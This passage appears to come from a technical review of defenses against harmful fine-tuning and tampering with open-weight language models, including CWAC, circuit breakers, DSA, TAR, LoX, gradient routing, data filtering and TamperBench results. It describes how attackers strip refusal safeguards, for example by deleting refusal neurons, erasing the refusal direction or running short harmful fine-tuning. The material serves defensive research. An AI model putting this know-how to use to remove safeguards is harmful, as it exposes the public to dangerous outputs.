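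Surprisingly, a penalty applied only during warm-up keeps the model safer through ten later passes without it. Du and colleagues attribute this to getting past the early drift, when the training loss is high and updates are large. Consistent with this, Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety in ordinary LoRA training generally worsened in the first two passes and then improved. A warm-up that penalized random directions equally strongly would show whether the refusal direction matters or whether any gentle start would have the same effect.

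Du and colleagues showed that the penalty needs to cover the whole network. With a light penalty on only the last layer, Llama 2's attack success rate was 48.3%, compared with 28.8% when all layers were penalized.

### Constraining both

Peng, Zhang and colleagues argue that constraints on weights or activations can't work separately. They start from the familiar split of a layer's output change into a weight term and an activation term. For a layer that computes $y = f(W_0h_0)$ before fine-tuning, and leaving out the product of the two changes,

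$$\Delta y \approx f'(W_0h_0)\odot\big(W_0\,\Delta h+\Delta W\,h_0\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Their method, Coupled Weight and Activation Constraints (CWAC), tries to limit both terms.

For the weights, they run the aligned model on harmful prompts that it refuses and collect the inputs to the last matrix of each chosen MLP layer as the columns of $X$. An update with $\Delta W X = 0$ would leave that matrix's outputs on those inputs unchanged. They decompose $XX^{\top}$, keep the directions $\hat U$ that the inputs barely use, and replace the update with

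$$\Delta W\,\Pi,\qquad \Pi=\hat U\hat U^{\top}.$$

If the harmful prompts use only the first of two inputs, this projection sets the first column of $\Delta W$ to zero, and fine-tuning can still change the second. The projection restricts which inputs the update acts on, whereas Safe LoRA and AsFT restrict the directions of its output.

The experiments use AdamW, which weakens the guarantee. The published procedure projects the gradient, but AdamW then rescales each entry separately. For example, if the harmful inputs lie along $(2,1)$, a projected gradient of $(1,-2)$ is perpendicular to them, but AdamW's first step would be roughly proportional to $(1,-1)$, which is not. The projection would have to come after the rescaling to have the intended effect.

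For the activations, they train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on about 100 million tokens, 70% of them from harmful prompts that the model refused, and select 100 features linked to refusal. During fine-tuning they run a batch of harmful prompts at every step and penalize changes in those features,

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\frac{\lambda}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\|z_b-z_b^{0}\|^2,$$

where $z_b$ and $z_b^0$ are the current and original feature strengths for harmful prompt $b$. Training the SAE took about 6.5 hours on one processor, and the constraints added less than 10% to the time for each pass.

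Four models were trained separately on sentiment, news topics and school mathematics. These are the average shares of unsafe responses, with task accuracy in parentheses.

| Model | Ordinary | SPPFT | AsFT | CWAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52.5% (85.0%) | 24.5% (70.3%) | 18.9% (78.1%) | 10.8% (85.1%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.0% (87.2%) | 20.2% (76.0%) | 17.6% (73.8%) | 9.8% (87.8%) |
| Mistral-7B | 64.5% (85.8%) | 36.8% (73.7%) | 33.7% (74.3%) | 24.2% (85.6%) |
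| Gemma-2-9B | 42.2% (90.7%) | 19.7% (84.0%) | 29.5% (86.4%) | 10.1% (91.6%) |

CWAC has the best averages, but it doesn't have the lowest harm on every task, despite the paper's claim that it does. On news topics, for example, freezing layers did slightly better in Mistral and Gemma. When half of the sentiment data was harmful, Llama 2 gave unsafe responses 30.8% of the time with CWAC and 82.0% with ordinary training. CWAC was much less protective at high learning rates, where unsafe responses reached 68%.

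### Does protection need both constraints?

On a fixed prompt, $\Delta h$ changes only if earlier weights change, so freezing the whole model prevents all drift without any activation constraint. The argument against weight constraints depends on the mistaken assumption that $\Delta h$ can change by itself.

Small weight changes can still add up. If each layer introduces an error of at most $\varepsilon$ and multiplies earlier errors by at most $k>1$, then after $L$ layers

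$$\|\Delta h_L\|\le \varepsilon\,\frac{k^L-1}{k-1}.$$

With 32 layers and $k=1.1$, the total could be about 200 times $\varepsilon$. The argument is sound for partial constraints such as CWAC's weight constraint, which covers only one type of matrix in the middle layers. Attention can still change the inputs to those matrices.

The case against activation constraints also applies only to partial constraints. A penalty on 100 features, applied over a sample of harmful prompts, leaves other features and prompts unconstrained. But if the final activations stayed the same for every prompt, and so did their conversion into token scores, the model's behavior couldn't change, however much its other weights did.

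Peng, Zhang and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the drift that is small only if both changes are small. The drift can be small even when this bound is large, because the two terms can cancel. For example, if $W_0\,\Delta h = (2,0)$ and $\Delta W\,h_0=(-2,0)$, their sum is zero.

Their ablation is better evidence for combining the constraints. The table shows the average share of unsafe responses, recalculated from their results for each task because two of the printed averages don't match them.

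| Model | Ordinary | Activation constraint | Weight constraint | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50.2% | 19.6% | 14.5% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 52.2% | 19.7% | 17.1% | 10.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.8% | 31.9% | 19.2% | 23.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 48.7% | 20.0% | 17.0% | 10.1% |

Each constraint alone produced most of the safety improvement. Using both clearly helped in Llama 3 and Gemma and helped slightly in Llama 2, but Mistral was safer with the weight constraint alone. The ordinary baseline for Llama 3 is 14 points lower here than in the main results, so differences of a few points may mean little. Combining the constraints looks worthwhile in most of these models, but the results don't show that it is necessary.

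### Protection without a separate safety subspace

Ponkshe and colleagues found that the main directions in which alignment changes the weights also matter for ordinary learning. This weakens the explanation behind Safe LoRA in particular. In their tests, harmful updates kept more of their effect when projected onto those directions than onto random ones.

Safe LoRA and AsFT did improve measured safety, but smaller updates explain the gains at least as well as a special safety subspace does. Hsu and colleagues got nearly the same results when they used a model fine-tuned on harmful examples, instead of the base model, as the reference. *SafeMERGE* (2025) reports that most Safe LoRA projections in Qwen-2 stayed the same with a reference model tuned on 500 safety examples. Safe LoRA therefore tolerates different reference models, but this doesn't show that any of the resulting subspaces is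 specific to safety.

The finding is less of a problem for ProCon, because ProCon doesn't assume a safety subspace in the weights. It needs only a direction whose reading affects refusal, and experiments by Arditi and colleagues give good evidence that such directions exist. However, ProCon depends on the prompts used to compute the direction.

CWAC's weight projection doesn't need a separate safety subspace either, since it is only meant to keep a matrix's outputs the same on harmful prompts. But it should interfere more with fine-tuning when structure is shared. If mathematics problems and harmful requests use the same input directions, blocking those directions also blocks some of the mathematics learning in that matrix. With CWAC, mathematics accuracy fell from 72.1% to 68.8% in Mistral but rose slightly in the other three models. In those three models, the unconstrained matrices may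 have done the learning instead, but they could also learn to bypass refusal.

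## Training open-weight models to resist tampering

An adversary who has downloaded a model's weights can ignore every constraint that helps a trusted fine-tuner, so the developer has to build in any resistance to tampering before release and can't change copies that have already been downloaded. When an update made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic in April 2025, OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that OpenAI can't do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than three million times a month.

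Open-weight models are also close to the frontier. The same paper cites estimates from 2024 and 2025 that the best of them trailed the best closed models by 6 to 12 months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka put the gap on general benchmarks at about three months. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months.

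Enough data and training can undo any safeguard, so tamper resistance is a matter of how much is needed. Researchers usually measure this in training steps, examples or tokens. Papers that propose a defense often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps. According to *Open Technical Problems*, outside testers have found that the best defenses withstand only several hundred steps. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training data could be a bigger obstacle for an adversary, but it is unclear how much bigger.

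### Refusing and not knowing

Refusal training teaches a model to withhold dangerous knowledge but leaves that knowledge in the model. An adversary only has to undo the tendency to refuse, which Qi and colleagues showed can take very few weight updates. If the model never had the knowledge, the adversary has to teach it, which takes relevant data and much more training.

Unlearning methods are meant to remove knowledge from a model. A model that answers poorly after unlearning may still have the knowledge and only have stopped expressing it. A better test is to train the model on the removed topic, alongside a model that had never been trained on it, and compare how quickly they learn. If the unlearned model learns much faster, it still had some of the knowledge.

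If a developer also publishes the base model, which has had no safety training, an adversary can avoid refusal safeguards by starting from that version. Removing knowledge before or during pretraining protects both the base model and the safety-trained one.

### Disrupting harmful activations

Andy Zou and colleagues introduced circuit breakers in 2024, in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. The method changes the activations that lead to a harmful answer so that later layers can't use them. If $h$ is the new activation at a chosen layer and $h^0$ is the original model's, the training objective is roughly

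$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[\cos(h,h^0)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}\big[\|h-h^0\|\big].$$

The first term turns activations on harmful text away from their old direction, and the second keeps activations on ordinary text where they were. For example, turning an activation on harmful text from $(3,4)$ to $(4,-3)$ lowers its cosine similarity with the original from 1 to 0 without changing its length.

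Representation noising, which Rosati and colleagues also published in 2024, instead trains the model so that its activations on harmful text resemble random noise. This is meant to leave less information for harmful fine-tuning to build on. Both methods add a fairly short round of training to a finished model.

The circuit-breaker objective changes the model's activations at release but doesn't measure how easily further training could reverse that change. In the example, the later layers may still be able to turn $(3,4)$ into a harmful answer, in which case an update that rotates the activation back would be enough to recover the old behavior. *Open Technical Problems* reports that adversarial fine-tuning has consistently undone the effects of leading safety-training and unlearning methods, often within dozens of steps.

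### Spreading refusal over many neurons

If refusal depends on a few neurons, someone who finds them can delete them. *No Single Neuron of Failure* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proposes Distributed Safety Alignment (DSA), a method meant to make many more neurons capable of supporting refusal.

The first step is to find the MLP neurons that refusal currently depends on. Xie and colleagues pair harmful requests with refusals and compute the loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}$ on the refusals. If neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$, its score is

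$$S_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\,-a_i\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}}{\partial a_i}\right)\right],$$

averaged over tokens and examples. This is a first-order estimate of how much the loss would rise if the neuron were zero. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a gradient of −0.3 scores 0.6. If the gradient were +0.3, zeroing the neuron should make refusal more likely, so the score would be 0. Orgad and colleagues kept the sign of their weight score for the same reason.

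Next, they rank all MLP neurons together and switch off the top 8,000 throughout the new training. On its own, this could move refusal to another small group of neurons, so they also switch off a random 15% of the remaining neurons for each token and divide the surviving activations by 0.85 to keep the average the same. For example, an activation of 1.7 becomes 0 if its neuron is switched off and 2 otherwise.

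While these neurons are switched off, the model is trained on refusals to harmful requests and on ordinary answers, which are weighted half as much. Only the MLP weights change, but they make up about 75% of all parameters. All the neurons are switched back on after training, so the finished model runs at its usual speed. Finding the neurons took 1.4 minutes for 1,000 examples, and training took 14.6 minutes and 61 gigabytes of memory.

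Xie and colleagues then deleted the neurons that looked most important for refusal in each finished model. The table shows how many of 313 harmful requests the models answered under the strongest version of this attack.

| Model | Original | Standard safety training | Earlier neuron-level training | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 279 | 245 | 183 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 270 | 255 | 56 | 18 |
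| Llama-3.2-3B | 176 | 22 | 20 | 7 |
| Phi-4 | 273 | 128 | 69 | 3 |

General damage doesn't explain the low numbers. After the deletion, the DSA version of Qwen2.5-7B still answered every harmless request in the test, and its mathematics score rose from 80.7% to 81.8%. In another test, refusal persisted after two successive rounds in which the researchers found and deleted the leading neurons.

However, the masks and dropout may account for only a small part of the improvement. When Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B without them, or with only one of the two, the model answered between 21 and 38 requests after the deletion. Plain fine-tuning therefore produced at least 89% of the drop from 279 to 9. The larger gap between DSA and standard safety training must come mostly from other training differences, such as the data or the choice of weights to update.

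The protection also depends on what the attack removes. With the refusal direction removed, the original Qwen2.5-7B answered 299 requests and the DSA version answered 289. The paper calls this "competitive", but it is almost no protection. In Llama-3.2-3B, DSA lowered the number from 133 to 17.

Many neurons can still write along the same direction. If one neuron adds 7 to the reading along $\hat r$, deleting it removes the whole reading. If 100 neurons add 0.07 each, deleting one removes only 1% of it, but erasing $\hat r$ still removes all of it. DSA may have spread refusal over neurons in Qwen without spreading it over directions. This doesn't always happen, since Dashtbani and Dmitrienko used a similar training method and also made a Llama model much more resistant to having its refusal direction erased.

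DSA also did poorly on one set of unsafe images. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that accepts images, gave harmful responses to 182 of 313 prompts even before any deletion. The main experiments don't test whether DSA resists fine-tuning, the attack that most concerns developers of open-weight models.

### Training against simulated attacks

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), makes fine-tuning part of the objective. At each training step, the developer copies the model, runs a short harmful fine-tuning attack on the copy, and measures how harmful the copy has become. If $A(\theta)$ stands for the weights after attack $A$, the objective is

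$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{A}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(A(\theta))\big] + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

The first term is low when the model stays safe after the attack. The second preserves ordinary answers and the activations that produce them. TAR searches for starting weights from which the simulated attacks make little progress, without assuming that safety is in any particular place.

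An exact gradient would have to account for how each attack step depends on the starting weights, which requires second derivatives. TAR approximates it with less computation by computing the gradient at the attacked weights and applying it to the original ones. Training still takes a lot of compute because every update includes a simulated attack. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained TAR models with 750 updates of 4 to 16 attack steps each, or 3,000 to 12,000 attack steps in all.

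The TAR abstract describes resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps in some versions and hundreds in others. The lower figure is closer to what outside testers have found for the best defenses. One likely weakness is that a developer can simulate only some attacks. *Open Technical Problems* notes that each method of this kind has used a narrow class of attacks in training, and suggests using a wider variety. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) explores a related idea, scaling the simulated attacks.

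SEAM, a 2025 method that Kuo and colleagues also studied, tries to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model. Let $g_h$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and $g_b$ the gradient on ordinary answers. A small step of size $\eta$ towards harmful answers changes the ordinary loss by about

$$-\eta\,g_b^{\top}g_h.$$

SEAM trains a model so that its gradients for harmful and benign tasks point in opposite directions. Fine-tuning the model to give harmful answers would then raise its loss on benign tasks and make it less capable. This holds only near the released weights, so a longer attack could reach weights where the gradients are no longer opposed.

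### Exaggerating what alignment changed

Low-rank extrapolation (LoX) needs no training at all. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, take the weight change from alignment, $\Delta W = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{base}}$, and strengthen its largest components:

$$W_{\text{LoX}} = W_{\text{base}} + \Delta W + \alpha\,U_kU_k^{\top}\Delta W,$$

where $U_k$ contains the $k$ strongest output directions from the SVD of $\Delta W$. To choose $k$, they add back the components one at a time until the base model is about as safe as the aligned one. Six were enough in their main Llama-2-7B model. With $\alpha = 1.25$, LoX makes those six components 2.25 times as strong and leaves the others unchanged. The cost is one SVD per weight matrix and some safety tests to choose $k$.

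They aligned the model themselves with DPO on 65,600 examples, applied LoX, and then fine-tuned it on five datasets. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on 100 harmful requests.

| Fine-tuning data | Without LoX | With LoX |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 11% | 0% |
| Alpaca | 32% | 9% |
| Dolly | 52% | 7% |
| 10 examples that change the model's identity | 84.3% | 42.3% |
| 100 harmful examples | 63% | 9% |

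Mathematics accuracy after fine-tuning was 36.5% with LoX and 37.1% without it, so the model could still learn a new task. The safety gains are large for so little work, but the attacks were small. When Perin and colleagues trained longer on Dolly and picked the most helpful version of each model, the ASR was 33% with LoX and 60% without. When they fine-tuned on mathematics at the highest learning rate they tried, LoX gave no benefit and was worse after the second pass over the data.

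How well LoX works also depends on the starting model. In a model aligned with only 22,500 examples, it raised the ASR after fine-tuning on the identity data from 69.3% to 81.3%. In two Mistral models, it lowered the ASR after fine-tuning on Alpaca by only three points, from 80% to 77% and from 69% to 66%. Stronger extrapolation isn't always possible, since one of those Mistral models wrote nonsense until the researchers cut $\alpha$ to 0.5.

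Perin and colleagues call the strengthened directions a safety subspace and report that LoX moves the model to a flatter region, farther from the boundary where safety fails. The second claim could be true even if the first is wrong. Ponkshe and colleagues found that the main alignment directions also matter for ordinary learning, but exaggerating a change that includes refusal could still give refusal a larger margin, which fine-tuning would take longer to wear down. This also explains why longer training and higher learning rates reduced the benefit.

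### Does distance in weight space predict resistance?

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) asked in *From Dormant to Deleted* why some unlearning methods resist relearning better than others. They used image classifiers small enough to retrain without the removed images, so they could compare the unlearned models with retrained ones. In the main experiment, they tried to make a classifier forget 500 unusual pictures of airplanes.

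Several unlearning methods, including circuit breakers, cut accuracy on those pictures to around 50%, about the same as the retrained model's. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on only the remaining pictures. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures returned to nearly 100% for the unlearned models but stayed at about 50% for the retrained one, so the unlearned models had never lost the information.

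Unlearning methods that moved the weights farther from the original model generally resisted relearning better. Siddiqui and colleagues also checked for a barrier, meaning a collapse in accuracy along the straight line between the original and unlearned weights. Barriers predicted resistance to relearning less reliably than distance did. One of their methods created a large barrier without moving the weights far, and it resisted relearning less well than methods that moved them farther.

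They turned the finding into two simple defenses. The first adds random noise to every weight and then retrains the model on the data it should keep. The other includes distance from the original weights $\theta_0$ in the objective,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}(\theta) - \lambda\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|.$$

Both methods resisted ten passes of relearning much better than earlier methods, even when the relearning data included 100 of the forgotten images. TAR added no resistance in the same setting. However, the new methods reduced accuracy on new images, and the most resistant methods had the lowest accuracy. The main runs used 100 passes over the data and the original training used 300, though the new methods did well after one pass.

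Distance predicted resistance among these methods, but distance alone can't be the cause. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, can move the weights a long way without changing any output or removing anything the network has learned. Distance is probably a sign that the method has overwritten old structure, and the loss of accuracy suggests that some useful structure is lost too.

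It is also uncertain whether the result carries over to language models, because repairing a large one after adding noise to all its weights could take a lot of data and compute. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) develops a related method that repeatedly blends the trained weights with random ones. If each blend is 90% current weights, the original weights make up only about 35% of the result after ten rounds.

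### Choosing a location during training

The methods so far start from a trained model. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues instead choose in advance which part of a network will store what it learns about a topic. When the training data concerns that topic, they block gradients so that mostly the chosen part learns. The developer deletes that part before release.

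A developer with perfect labels could just leave the topic out of the training data. Routing is more useful when the labels are incomplete, because related material also tends to end up in the reserved part. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. In one experiment, they routed only the token "California" to one entry of the residual stream. After training, that entry was also associated with unrouted tokens such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

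In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) improved the method and named their version Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). They sort the training data into three groups.

| Data | What runs | What learns |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as the topic to remove | Whole network | Reserved part only |
| Labeled as safe to keep | Network without the reserved part | Everything else |
| Unlabeled | Whole network | Whole network |

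Training the model on safe examples without using its reserved part prepares it for the later deletion of that part. Earlier routing methods blocked gradients as they passed through activations, which disturbed learning elsewhere and let some information through. SGTM computes the gradients normally and then discards those for the weights that should not change.

To measure leakage, Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on English and Spanish stories and tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. When they left 20% of the Spanish text unlabeled, the finished model had learned about as much from those 144 million tokens as an ordinary model would from 965,000, so less than 1% of the information had leaked outside the reserved part. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, though that range is very small.

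In a more realistic test, they removed biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. SGTM needed 5% to 6% more compute than normal training to reach the same general ability. They then fine-tuned the finished models on a mixture that was half biology, and counted the biology tokens each needed to match a model trained on everything.

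| Method | Steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, an unlearning method applied after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The original training data contained about 137 million biology tokens, and relearning biology after SGTM took roughly two thirds as many. This is good evidence that most of the knowledge was gone. Some of the delay may reflect a slightly weaker model, since SGTM also did worse on general text. When the researchers compared the SGTM model with a filtered model whose training they had stopped early at the same general ability, the two converged in the later stages of relearning. The researchers measured prediction loss, which may not track the ability to complete a dangerous task.

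*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien and colleagues, tested filtering on a real danger by removing documents related to biological threats before pretraining. According to *Open Technical Problems*, filtering took less than 1% as much compute as training the model, and the protection lasted through thousands of steps of fine-tuning. This is the strongest result of any approach here. However, Shilov and colleagues report that although a classifier from this work caught 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The classifier removed more than 8% of the training data.

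Filtering is limited because a model that lacks a piece of knowledge may still use it when someone supplies it in the prompt. The filtered model could answer questions about biological threats when the prompt contained the relevant text. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to have the same weakness. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breakers helped with this problem, but fine-tuning could remove them.

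Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for tendencies. *Open Technical Problems* concludes that removing a whole scientific or engineering field from the training data can give lasting protection, while filtering for toxicity or compliance with harmful requests does not. A model can learn to comply from a few examples, but it needs many more to learn a field of biology.

### Which defenses held in TamperBench

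These methods are difficult to compare from their own papers because each paper chose its own attacks and measures. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to test defenses under the same conditions. They applied nine attacks to 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, including five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Two attacks used harmless data, six used harmful fine-tuning, and one perturbed the model's internal vectors.

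For each pair of model and attack, they tried 40 training settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult knowledge test, by no more than 10%. They measured harm with StrongREJECT, which scores responses from 0 to 1 by how far they comply and how specific and convincing they are. Every model scored above 0.74 under its worst attack.

The defended models included one with circuit breakers and one with CRL, a later method that extends the same idea. The table compares the two most successful defenses with the undefended model.

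| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Worst attack | Average, harmless data | MMLU-Pro before attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0.88 | 0.35 | about 45% |
| CRL | 0.87 | 0.26 | about 45% |
| TAR | 0.76 | not given | about 18% |

CRL helped a little with accidental damage and hardly at all against an adversary. TAR lowered the worst result, but it also sharply reduced the model's MMLU-Pro score, to 18%, which isn't far above guessing because most questions offer ten options. About 8 points of that drop came from failing to answer in the requested format, and the rest from wrong answers. A weaker model gives less specific and convincing harmful answers, so some of TAR's lower harm score may reflect lost ability.

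Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defenses to three models themselves, producing 21 more defended models. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, four of the seven changed average harm under malicious attacks by no more than 0.04. One of these was RSN-Tune, which trains selected safety neurons. Two other defenses cut MMLU-Pro scores on the Llama models to between 7% and 9% and still left average harm at 0.70 or higher. TAR lowered average harm from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

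Some of the defenses worked against a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. With tuned settings, a defense called Booster cut the harm score for Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Against full-strength LoRA training, the harm score was at least 0.82 for all versions of both defenses. These methods could therefore be useful to a company that fine-tunes on data with a few harmful examples, even though they don't stop an adversary.

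Larger models weren't more resistant either. In a smaller set of tests, fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples brought Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, slightly higher than the 8-billion-parameter models from the same families. TamperBench covers only refusal safeguards, so these results don't show how well filtered models resist tampering. It also doesn't include DSA or LoX. Kuo and colleagues found that some defenses built to resist fine-tuning also fail against changes to a model that take less compute.

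### Concentrated or spread out

Sparse safety regions are useful to a developer who controls later training, because a small region is easier to freeze and one direction is easier to monitor than thousands of neurons. But they also give an adversary a small target. Spreading refusal across more of the model makes it harder to delete but also harder to monitor, and may increase its overlap with ordinary abilities.

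Deletion and fine-tuning also test different things. Suppose a model's refusal score is the sum of 100 weights, each with an input of 1. In one version, one weight accounts for the whole score, and in the other, all 100 contribute equally.

| | One weight of 10, the rest 0 | 100 weights of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Score at release | 10 | 10 |
| After deleting the largest weight | 0 | 9.9 |
| After training lowers every weight by 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

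Spreading the score protects it almost completely from the deletion but not at all from the training step, because the gradient updates every weight at once. Real networks aren't linear, so redundancy might slow fine-tuning somewhat. Still, the example shows why DSA's strong results against deletion don't imply similar results against fine-tuning.

For dangerous knowledge, the developer can avoid the conflict by concentrating the knowledge in one part of the model during training and deleting that part before release, which leaves the adversary nothing to locate. The developer can't delete refusal, because the released model needs it. Whether refusal is stored in one place or many, the adversary receives all of it with the weights.
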